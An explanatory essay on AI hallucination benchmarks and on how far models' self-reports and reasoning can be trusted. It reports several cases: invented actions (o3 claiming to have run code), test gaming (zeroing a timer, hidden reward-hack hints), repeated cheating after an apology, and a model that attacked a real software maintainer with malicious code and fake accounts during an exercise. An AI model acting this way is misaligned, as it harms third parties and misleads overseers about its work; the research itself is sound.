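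The Karpathy answer does not fit this explanation well, because the model's estimate of its own knowledge was wrong. A stronger tendency to act on that estimate would not have helped. Many of the most damaging false answers may be similar, since people tend to ask about subjects that are at least somewhat familiar, and partial knowledge of a subject makes it easier to produce a plausible wrong answer.

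Other errors don't come from guessing. A model that has read on many web pages that Sydney is the capital of Australia won't register that it doesn't know the capital, and will say "Sydney" as steadily as it says "Paris" for France. A model that reports a 30-day notice period from a contract that says 60 may have the correct number in its activations, as in the experiment with 50 candidates, with no sign anywhere that it is about to give the wrong one.

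## How far can hallucination be trained away?

Developers can train a model to abstain only where its internal calculations differ between guessing and recalling a learned fact. AA-Omniscience, a test from the comparison company Artificial Analysis, measures how well models abstain instead of guessing. As of December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have a hallucination rate of about 4 percent on the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly and has the best overall score, but its hallucination rate works out to more than 50 percent.

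### One set of answers, three scores

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed the test to penalise wrong guesses, because most benchmarks reward guessing over abstention. According to the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the original version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and an abstention scores 0. If C is the percentage of questions a model gets right and W the percentage it gets wrong, the three published scores are

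$$\text{accuracy}=C,\qquad \text{net score}=C-W,\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{W}{100-C}$$

The denominator of the last fraction counts wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions, so the hallucination rate ignores every question the model got right. It measures how often a model that doesn't give the right answer gives a wrong one, rather than a partial one or none.

In Artificial Analysis' current ranking, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67. The difference, 12, is the percentage of questions it answered wrongly. It abstained or answered only in part on the remaining 9 percent. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, which is 12 out of 21, or 57 percent, though rounding in the published scores means it could be anywhere from about 51 to 63 percent.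 The chance that a full answer from Fable 5.2 on this test is false is much smaller, at 12 in 91, or 13 percent.

A model can answer most questions correctly and still guess on most of the rest, partly because knowing more raises the expected score from guessing. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50 percent sure. If a model can answer 79 percent of the questions but can't tell which ones, its best policy is to answer everything, for a net score of 58 and a hallucination rate of 100 percent. A similar model that can answer only 30 percent should answer nothing, and its hallucination rate would be zero. Fable 5.2 scores 9 points above 58, so it can tell to some extent which questions it can't answer. Its remaining gaps may also be hard for it to detect. Most names will be familiar to a model trained on text about nearly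 everything, and a familiar name was enough to switch off Claude 3.5 Haiku's warning in the Karpathy example.

Gemini 4 Carbon declines to answer far more often, and its accuracy must be lower. With a rate of 4 percent, an accuracy much above 65 percent would give it one of the three best net scores, but Fable 5.2 holds all three at different settings. If a model like Carbon got, say, 60 percent of questions right, it would get only 1.6 percent wrong. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

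| Cost of a wrong answer | Fable 5.2 | Model with 60% accuracy and a 4% rate | Program that always says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 60 | 0 |
| 1 | 67 | 58.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 43 | 55.2 | 0 |

The more cautious model scores higher than Fable 5.2 once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 1.8, which corresponds to wanting an answer only when the model is at least 65 percent sure.

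Judging models by hallucination rate alone favors those that decline to answer. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate in the version 1 ranking of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1 percent. The program in the last column, which never answers, would have a rate of zero. It would also have come fourth on the net score when the test came out in November 2025, because all but three of the models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

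### Knowing more, or guessing less?

Version 1.1 dropped saturated questions, which had become too easy to be useful for comparing models, and most models score lower on it as a result. Removing a question that a model got right lowers the model's accuracy and net score, even though the model hasn't changed. Comparing a score on one version with a score on the other therefore doesn't show how much a model has improved.

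Within version 1, the best net score rose from slightly above 0 in November 2025 to 44 in September 2026. Anthropic's best model improved over that period through higher accuracy, not more abstention. The leader in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a hallucination rate of 48 percent and a net score close to zero, which implies it got about a third of the questions right and about a third wrong. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67 percent and a net score of 43, so it got 24 percent wrong, and its hallucination rate was about 73 percent. It was more likely than Claude 4.1 Opus to give a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, but it gave fewer wrong answers overall because it had the right one much more often.

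Hallucinations can become rarer in two ways, and a headline rate may reflect only one of them. The Gemini 4 models show that a developer can also get the rate very low by making a model hold back from answering. In the launch results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, at 26 or 28 percent (the announcement gives both figures).

Developers also publish rates from their own tests, and these are harder to interpret. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave the model's hallucination rate on an internal test as 4.2 percent. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the figure in the announcement was later changed to 2 percent and then back to 4.2. The rate for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2 percent to 9.4 and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is about as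 large as Astra's rate itself. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that OpenAI's technical report on the model didn't give the number of test items. Judging by its place in the rankings that month, Astra's hallucination rate on version 1 of AA-Omniscience was between 13 and 60 percent. The tests differ, so both figures could be right, but a buyer who saw only the 4.2 percent might expect a much more reliable model.

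### Long conversations with citations

AA-Omniscience consists of separate factual questions, but lawyers and doctors are more likely to ask for an explanation with sources, then ask a follow-up. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations of this kind. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and every prompt includes an instruction to support factual claims with citations.

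In the first three subjects, an AI judge takes up to five claims from each answer and searches for the source cited for each claim, downloading the full text if necessary. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support what the model attributed to it. In programming, the judge marks the whole answer as a hallucination if the code installs or imports a nonexistent package or calls a nonexistent function.

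The table gives the average over all four subjects for two of the best models, followed by the two kinds of failure on research questions. "Thinking" means the model reasoned in writing before answering.

| Model | Hallucination rate, all subjects | Research: wrong or missing source | Research: source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |
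| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |

These rates are much higher than Gemini's 4 percent, but they measure something different. A true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination here. Without web search, the model also has to remember what a paper says in detail, and half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Most researchers couldn't do that either, but most would admit it. The judge is also imperfect. On about 120 claims that two people had also checked, it agreed with them 87.9 percent of the time about whether the source supported the claim, while the two people agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time. The models in the table are now about a year old, and Fan and colleagues found that newer and larger ones did better. The rate was 71.8 percent for GPT-5 without thinking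 and 58.8 percent for its successor, GPT-5.2.

In the subjects with citations, the models hallucinated more in later turns of the conversations, apparently because they built on their own mistakes. Tests that ask single questions can't detect this problem. Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later. In programming, the models hallucinated less in later turns, because the follow-up questions tended to narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function.

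### What has faded since 2022

Models are changing fast, so a published weakness may not last long. In a Stanford study, *The shelf life of LLM findings* (November 2026), Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend line to each effect and called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026. They found that 44 percent had expired, 34 percent had weakened, 16 percent had persisted and 6 percent had grown stronger.

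The Russian article *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026) puts the average lifetime of the expired effects at about 16 months. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers reported it, while a tendency to describe Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

The finding that models often invent references is among those that no longer hold. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews, and 55 percent of the works it cited were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invent references, though some still do. In a commentary also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Stephen Turner (2026) says the best models' rate of invented references is at or approaching zero.

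This fits Kalai and Vempala's theory, in which the unavoidable errors concern facts that appear only once in the training data, whereas the titles of papers tend to appear repeatedly. Queen and Zou list hallucinations in niche domains among the findings that have weakened but still hold. In HalluHard, models also failed far more often on what a paper says than on whether it exists. Fan and colleagues similarly suggest that this is because the web repeats titles much more often than the details inside papers.

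Scientific papers from 2025 still contained many hallucinated citations. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were hallucinated. They were most common in fields that had adopted AI quickly, and in papers by small teams and early-career researchers. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. This doesn't conflict with the Stanford result, since papers from 2025 reflect the models of that year or earlier, and many authors use cheaper models than the best available. A low error rate can also produce many errors when enough people use the tool.

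Gubailovsky's headline is half right about flattery. Praise that follows the user's stated preference was one of the three findings that had grown stronger. But six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception no longer held, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when challenged. Sycophancy as a whole hasn't grown, according to Queen and Zou. Models now defend facts better, but their opinions of a user's work have become less independent.

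The study probably overstates how quickly weaknesses disappear in general, because it covers widely cited findings. Developers have strong reason to fix well-known failures, such as miscounting the Rs in "strawberry".

### What the remedies cost

A reward that penalises wrong answers follows the threshold rule, and on short questions it can prevent many wrong answers while losing few right ones. Compared with the original Llama model, Wei and colleagues' three-way reward prevented about 30 wrong answers for each right answer lost. Their other method, training on examples that answer "I don't know" where the model lacks the knowledge, prevented fewer than two for each right answer lost.

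The large difference may arise because the two methods treat questions at the edge of the model's knowledge differently. Under the reward, a right answer to a hard question still earns a full point, so training can reinforce it. In a fixed set of examples, "I don't know" is the only acceptable reply to a question beyond the model's knowledge, however close the model was to the answer, and the model may extend that reply to questions that only look similar. However, both figures come from one small model, and penalties can also backfire.

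In long answers, it is harder to see what useful information a model leaves out to avoid errors. Wizwand's *Hallucination Suppression on HealthBench Hallu*, a ranking of models on medical questions, lists results for Baichuan-M3 with and without "fact-aware" reinforcement learning. With this training, the share of the model's claims that the evidence refuted fell from 4.68 to 2.45 percent, and the share that remained uncertain fell from 3.64 to 2.07 percent. These are good results, but they don't show whether the answers also contained fewer claims. Suppose a reply about a drug makes 20 claims, one of them false. If the model drops its five least certain claims, including the false one, its error rate falls from 5 percent to zero, but one of the four true claims it dropped may have warned the patient about an interaction with another medicine. Fan and colleagues raise the same concern about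 tests that measure only accuracy, and try to reduce the problem by sampling the same number of claims from each answer.

Web search can add right answers while removing wrong ones, because it gives the model facts it never learned. GPT-5-thinking scored 55 percent on SimpleQA without search and 95.1 percent with it. About 3 percent of the test's own answers are wrong, so there is hardly any room left to improve. In OpenAI's charts of average hallucination rates, the best models had a rate of 3.7 percent without browsing and 1.0 percent with it on FActScore, a test of longer factual writing.

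Search takes time and money, and it works badly when the model lacks the knowledge to choose the right search terms. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a programmer's question about "MCP" (Model Context Protocol). A model that interprets it as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing. A model can also find the right document and misread it. In HalluHard, search removed most of GPT-5.2's invented sources on research questions, but the sources still didn't support half of its claims. One cause was that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found. Search even slightly raised Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on programming questions, from 25.7 to 29.0 percent.

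Having models reason more is a less dependable remedy. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions fell from 46.4 percent with no reasoning to 28.8 percent with a little, rose to 33.5 percent with a medium amount, and fell to 25.7 percent with the most. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45 percent however much it reasoned, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. Fan and colleagues point out that models that reason more tend to write longer answers with more references, which gives them more chances to make mistakes.

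### Does the restraint carry over?

A model could get a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience because it generally avoids asserting what it doesn't know, or because it has learned only that "I don't know" is a good reply to a hard quiz question. Its score would be the same either way, just as the two rules both fitted every maze with a red door. Only testing the model in a different situation can show which it has learned.

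Memorised test questions don't seem to explain the scores. Artificial Analysis published 600 of its original questions and kept the others private, so a model trained on the published ones would score higher on them than on the private ones. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were 0.2 points lower on average. But the private questions look just like the public ones, so this check would not detect a habit that a model shows only on questions in that format.

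For a side experiment in HalluHard, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. Models abstained substantially more often on these than in the long conversations. We would expect this if models had learned restraint mainly for short questions, but other explanations are possible. In a long answer, a model can skip what it doesn't know and write about something else, so a low rate of abstention isn't a fault in itself. The long answers also required citations, which are easy to get wrong.

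Length alone can't be the problem, because GPT-5 models without web search had a hallucination rate of about 1 percent on LongFact, a test that also asks for long answers. On HalluHard, GPT-5-thinking had a rate of 64.8 percent. LongFact covers topics that the web documents thoroughly, and it doesn't require a source for each claim. A model can therefore seem very truthful over several paragraphs if it knows the subject well, so LongFact is a poor test of how it behaves when it doesn't.

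On the short questions, models were also more likely to abstain when asked about an invented painting or paper than about a real but obscure one, even though the wording was the same. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains enough traces of an obscure work to prompt a guess. A test that relies on invented names would therefore underestimate how often a model guesses when users ask about minor but real artists.

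The honesty that GPT-5 learned from training on impossible tasks also carried over only weakly to less familiar kinds of unanswerable questions. The increase in praise tailored to the user's opinion is weaker evidence that training has not made models truthful in general, since praise is often a matter of opinion. Still, a model that had learned to be truthful in general should not praise the same essay more when the user likes it.

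On balance, the evidence suggests that models have learned several partly connected habits rather than one general rule. Models have learned to decline obviously unanswerable questions, and many have learned to decline hard factual ones, but both habits weaken when a question concerns something the model has only partly learned or asks for a detailed answer with sources.

Test designers have started to apply the penalty to longer work. In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which Artificial Analysis built with the legal AI company Harvey, models carry out 120 legal tasks and three judges grade the documents they produce. A document gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. If developers begin to choose models by scores like this one, they will favor models that leave a gap in a legal brief over models that invent a precedent to fill it.

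## How far can a model's account of its own tendencies be trusted?

A user who doubts a birthday given by a model can ask whether it made the date up, and a developer can ask whether the model tends to flatter people or cut corners. The model's answer is a self-report, a statement about its own knowledge, reasoning, motives or tendencies. It is hard to know how far to trust a self-report, because the same training produced both the report and the tendency it describes.

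Some self-reports only imitate how people talk. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cite an early GPT model that described feeling hunger pangs. Other self-reports repeat phrases that post-training rewarded. A self-report can also be a hallucination. A model asked why it chose a word may make up a plausible reason, much as it would make up a date.

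A statement that a model was trained to make is weak evidence, even when it is true. Suppose developers train a model until it says "I don't flatter users" 99 percent of the time if it doesn't flatter them and 95 percent of the time if it does. After hearing the statement, someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should raise their estimate that the model doesn't flatter users from 50 to 51 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument about friendliness, because developers trained models repeatedly until they claimed to be friendly. By the same reasoning, a model's admission of a tendency would be much better evidence if training had discouraged that admission.

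### Two tests of introspection

A self-report can be accurate without self-knowledge. A model may generate the sentence "I sometimes invent references" because its training data included newspaper articles about language models doing this. For the report to count as introspection, the internal state it describes must also have caused it.

One test is to change the internal state while leaving the prompt alone. If the report changes to match, the state probably had some influence on it. Another is to compare the model with an outside observer, such as a second model that has seen plenty of the first one's behaviour. If M is the model and O the observer, M should do better:

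$$\text{accuracy}(M \text{ predicts } M) > \text{accuracy}(O \text{ predicts } M)$$

In a similar comparison, Kadavath and colleagues found that each of two models gave slightly higher predictions of its own success on the questions that only it could answer.

A model can pass either test without observing itself. If researchers push its activations towards the concept of the ocean and ask what it is thinking about, it may well answer "the ocean". But it might give the same answer if they asked for a holiday destination, because the push makes it more likely to mention the ocean whatever the question. Researchers call this causal bypassing, because the state affects the words without anything like self-observation. A model may also predict its own behaviour better than an observer does only because the observer is a weaker model, so the observer should be at least as capable.

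### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers naturally take it as an account of how the model reached the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption by adding a known influence to the prompt. In one version, the correct answer to every example question was (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then picked (A) more often on new questions, and accuracy across 13 tasks fell by as much as 36 percent.

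The model changed its written reasoning to fit the bias. One question was whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible. It is, since Rooney was a footballer and the eighteen is a line on the pitch. But when the bias favoured "implausible", the model wrote that the phrase probably belonged to another sport. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations for answers that followed the bias, and only one mentioned the bias.

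Those models had little training in reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two that had much more. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

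Researchers trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to use the hint on more than 99 percent of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2 percent of the time. A developer who read only the reasoning would hardly ever have found the loophole.

Written reasoning can still be informative, though more so about a complicated plan than about a simple bias. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down. But Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that models have much more trouble hiding what they are doing when a task is too hard to complete without written steps.

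Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with the calculation inside the model. One group of features estimated the sum, while another determined from the 6 and the 9 that its last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It had probably learned this explanation from text in which people explain addition, and its actual method from having to predict the answers to sums. Training did not specifically require the two to match.

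The same researchers gave Haiku a calculation it couldn't do internally, five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and told it that the user had got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that five times 0.8 was 4. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the user's 4 to find a cosine that fit. Here the written steps partly reflected the real calculation, but in the wrong order.

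### Invented actions and human explanations

Models also give false accounts of what they have done. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research organisation Transluce tested a version of o3 that had no tool for running code. It often claimed to have run code, sometimes on the laptop mentioned earlier. When a user asked for a large random prime number, o3 supplied one and claimed to have tested it with a program. The user objected that the number wasn't prime, and o3 replied that it had made a mistake copying the number from the terminal, although it had no terminal.

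Transluce points out that o3's written reasoning is discarded after each turn. When the user objected, the model's input contained the number and its earlier claim, but not the reasoning that produced them. Nothing in that input would have allowed it to give an accurate history, so its second answer was not necessarily a cover-up. It could have answered that it had no record, but instead it wrote what a programmer might say after making such a mistake.

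People also give inaccurate accounts of their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and 12 percent chose the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked about it directly.

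Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's explanations with the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. The two were often very similar, so people failed the observer test. This suggests that they were applying general theories about why anyone would make such a choice. The comparison mainly shows that a fluent and confident explanation is possible without access to the cause. It doesn't make a model's explanations any more reliable, and people can at least usually remember simple facts about themselves, such as whether they own a laptop.

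### Predicting and describing one's own behaviour

Some experiments have found that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about their behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as what the second character of their answer to a given prompt would be. They also trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same records of that behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 percent of the time.

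Binder and colleagues then changed a model's behaviour with more training. Its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour, although the researchers had not trained it to predict that behaviour. This result also meets a version of the first test. The model probably works out part of the answer it would give and uses that to predict the property. This gives it real access to what it would answer, but no insight into why. The advantage also disappeared on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a longer piece of writing.

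*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) reports a negative result from 21 open models. Song's team asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical and compared its answers with the probabilities it gave to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than a very similar model's answers would be expected to. Part of the disagreement with Binder's team may arise because that team, unlike Song's, had trained its models to predict their own behavior.

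Models can sometimes describe tendencies they learned in training. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on choices between gambles in which the example answer was always the riskier option. The examples never described this pattern, but the model afterwards described itself as bold and rated its appetite for risk as high. Another version, trained to write insecure code, reported that its code was insecure. When given a choice of answers, some models could also recognise that their behaviour depended on a hidden trigger, but they generally couldn't state the trigger when asked an open-ended question.

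The models had not read these descriptions of themselves anywhere, which rules out the newspaper explanation. Causal bypassing is harder to rule out. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning of this kind often amounts to adding one fixed direction to the model's activations. A direction that represents risk could make the model both choose risky gambles and use the word "risky" when describing itself. The self-report would then be correct, and useful to a developer, even though the model had observed nothing about itself.

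### Noticing a planted concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised in 2025, which is harder for a model to pass without introspecting. Researchers record a model's activations on a text in capital letters and subtract its activations on an ordinary text. The difference is a direction that represents "all caps". They then tell the model that they may have injected a "thought" into its activations, add the direction on some trials and nothing on others, and ask whether it notices anything.

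Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time when the researchers chose the right layer and strength. Other models did so less often. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of about zero. It also relays an argument that this test is better than most because the "all caps" direction has no obvious connection to the idea of having received an injection, so it shouldn't by itself make the model report one. An injection could still make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything, so researchers also need to ask unrelated questions during injections.

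Because false alarms are so rare, a reported detection is strong evidence of an injected concept, while a denial is only weak evidence against one. If researchers inject a concept on half of all trials and the model reports nothing, the chance that there was an injection falls only from 50 percent to 0.8/1.8, or 44 percent. The 20 percent detection rate also comes from favourable conditions, in which the concept was deliberately planted and the model knew what to look for.

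Lindsey also tested whether models check their own intentions. The researchers put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. Models tended to call the word an accident. But if the researchers injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often said it had meant to write the word and gave a reason. This change shows that the earlier activations affected its answer. But the model made up the reason, so the same reply contained some introspection and some confabulation.

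*Latent Introspection* (2026) has since repeated the injection test on open models, finding signs of detection in Qwen-32B and two larger models. In all three, the signal was clearer in the middle layers than in the final ones, where the model selects its words. A model can therefore deny an injection despite internal evidence of it, much as the models discussed earlier answered questions despite internal signs that they didn't know the answer.

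The prompt strongly affects whether that evidence reaches the output. Detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in language models might work, according to the summary in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. With Llama-70B, this kind of information lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. A reader can't take a model's answers about its internal state at face value when background information in the prompt can change them this much.

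*Latent Introspection* also measured how much information the reports carried about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. The best result was 1.66 bits, about half of the 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) that perfect identification would yield.

Training helps more. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa in which light fine-tuning let models detect injections with up to 95.5 percent accuracy. The models correctly named 71.2 percent of concepts that had not appeared in the training, with no false alarms. Default prompts evidently leave much of this ability unused. *Latent Introspection* discusses a stricter philosophical view, on which introspection requires both privileged access and second-order computation, meaning roughly that the model must represent the state as its own. A trained detector for odd activations might not meet that standard, though it might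 still satisfy a developer.

None of these experiments shows that a model can report why it invented a citation. An injected concept is a single strong disturbance, and a tendency to guess may not be that simple.

### Stated judgement and conduct

A model may judge an action accurately and still not act on that judgement. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of chatbots that fed users' delusions, and consider two explanations. ChatGPT may use what it knows about psychosis when answering a question about it, but fail to do so six hours into a conversation with a person in crisis. Or it may be pursuing something other than the user's welfare, such as a certain kind of user satisfaction or an upbeat tone. They favour a mixture of peculiar drives as the explanation, but admit that they can only speculate. They also cite a programmer's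 report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet apologised when caught cheating and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot, so its apology did not predict its later behaviour.

A security incident in July 2026 let researchers study the gap in a controlled way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had given Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world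 harm resulted.

The model's reasoning referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had misunderstood the situation, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

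After about four such edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the edits didn't reduce how often it attacked. With 16 edits, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" sharply reduced the attacks, to 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition worked far better than facts from which the model could have inferred that it should stop.

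Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. These six included GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and several versions of Claude. The result depends partly on the question, because when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what models said and what they did was clear in only three (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

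A model may form its judgement only when it is asked for one. In the runs where a model attacked, it considered real-world harm at all in its written reasoning 11 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the model. The written reasoning in the other runs gives no sign that the model weighed the harm before acting. Its answer to a direct question could therefore be a sound assessment that it never made during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalise better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

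When models did consider the question, they often found arguments for dismissing it. Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model, including less capable versions of Claude, so the researchers doubt that lack of ability explains them. They call this "motivated reasoning", probably directed at finishing the task.

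The one-sidedness is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Since the maintainer really was a person, most arguments for that conclusion would be sound, and bad arguments would tend to fall on the other side even if the model had no bias. The comparison between models is stronger evidence, and so is the fact that Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it got further into the task, despite finding no good evidence for this.

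In a larger test with 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60 percent of runs, compared with 0.3 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for GPT-5.5. The rates for Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 were nearly the same, but their written reasoning differed. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles as its reason for holding back, whereas Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if the obstacles were smaller. Its stated reason is relatively believable because it makes the model look worse.

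The newer Claude models suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment. They may have behaved well for that reason, which is another possible explanation for the low rate for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in 2 percent of runs, yet in 45 percent it identified the purpose correctly when the researchers asked afterwards. A model may therefore be able to recognise a test even when its reasoning doesn't mention one. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on reasoning and answers from the models they were investigating, and had no clear way to verify either.

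### Training models to confess

One response is to reward accurate self-reports directly. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to add a confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow and whether it followed each one. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

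The separation matters because a single grade for the whole output would punish a model for admitting that its work is unfinished. With separate grades, the model keeps any reward for its answer and gets a further reward for the admission. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for code that would run impossibly fast. The model set the timer to zero so that the test would show no time passing, then admitted doing so.

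OpenAI reports that, on average across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke a rule and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. That percentage includes cases in which the model behaved well in the total. If the model had misbehaved in half of the cases, it would have failed to confess to about 9 percent of its violations. If it had misbehaved in a tenth, it would have failed to confess to 44 percent. To judge how far to trust a confession that reports no violation, a reader therefore also needs the rate of misbehaviour.

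A confession doesn't prevent the behaviour, and it is still a trained output that depends on a judge who can recognise the truth. OpenAI found that in many cases where a model failed to confess, it was confused about whether it had broken a rule. Confessions are therefore of limited use against false answers like the one about Karpathy, where the model apparently had no internal warning that it was wrong. They are better suited to the overstated reports of success that Greenblatt described, where the model gave the right account as soon as he asked.

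### Translating activations into text

A different approach avoids asking the model and tries to read its activations instead. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that produces the reading in ordinary English. It uses two further copies of the model. A verbaliser V takes an activation h and writes a short explanation. A reconstructor R sees only that explanation and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction:

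$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

The verbaliser first trains on summaries of the text that the model was reading, so that it learns to write intelligible English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the reconstructor can recover 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations from the finished explanations.

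The explanations can reveal things that a model leaves out of its own account. In one test, the prompt showed Claude Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers, and then a user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations did. The researchers edited the explanations so that even numbers were penalised, turned the edited text back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The explanations had therefore captured something that influenced the answer, as the first test of introspection also required.

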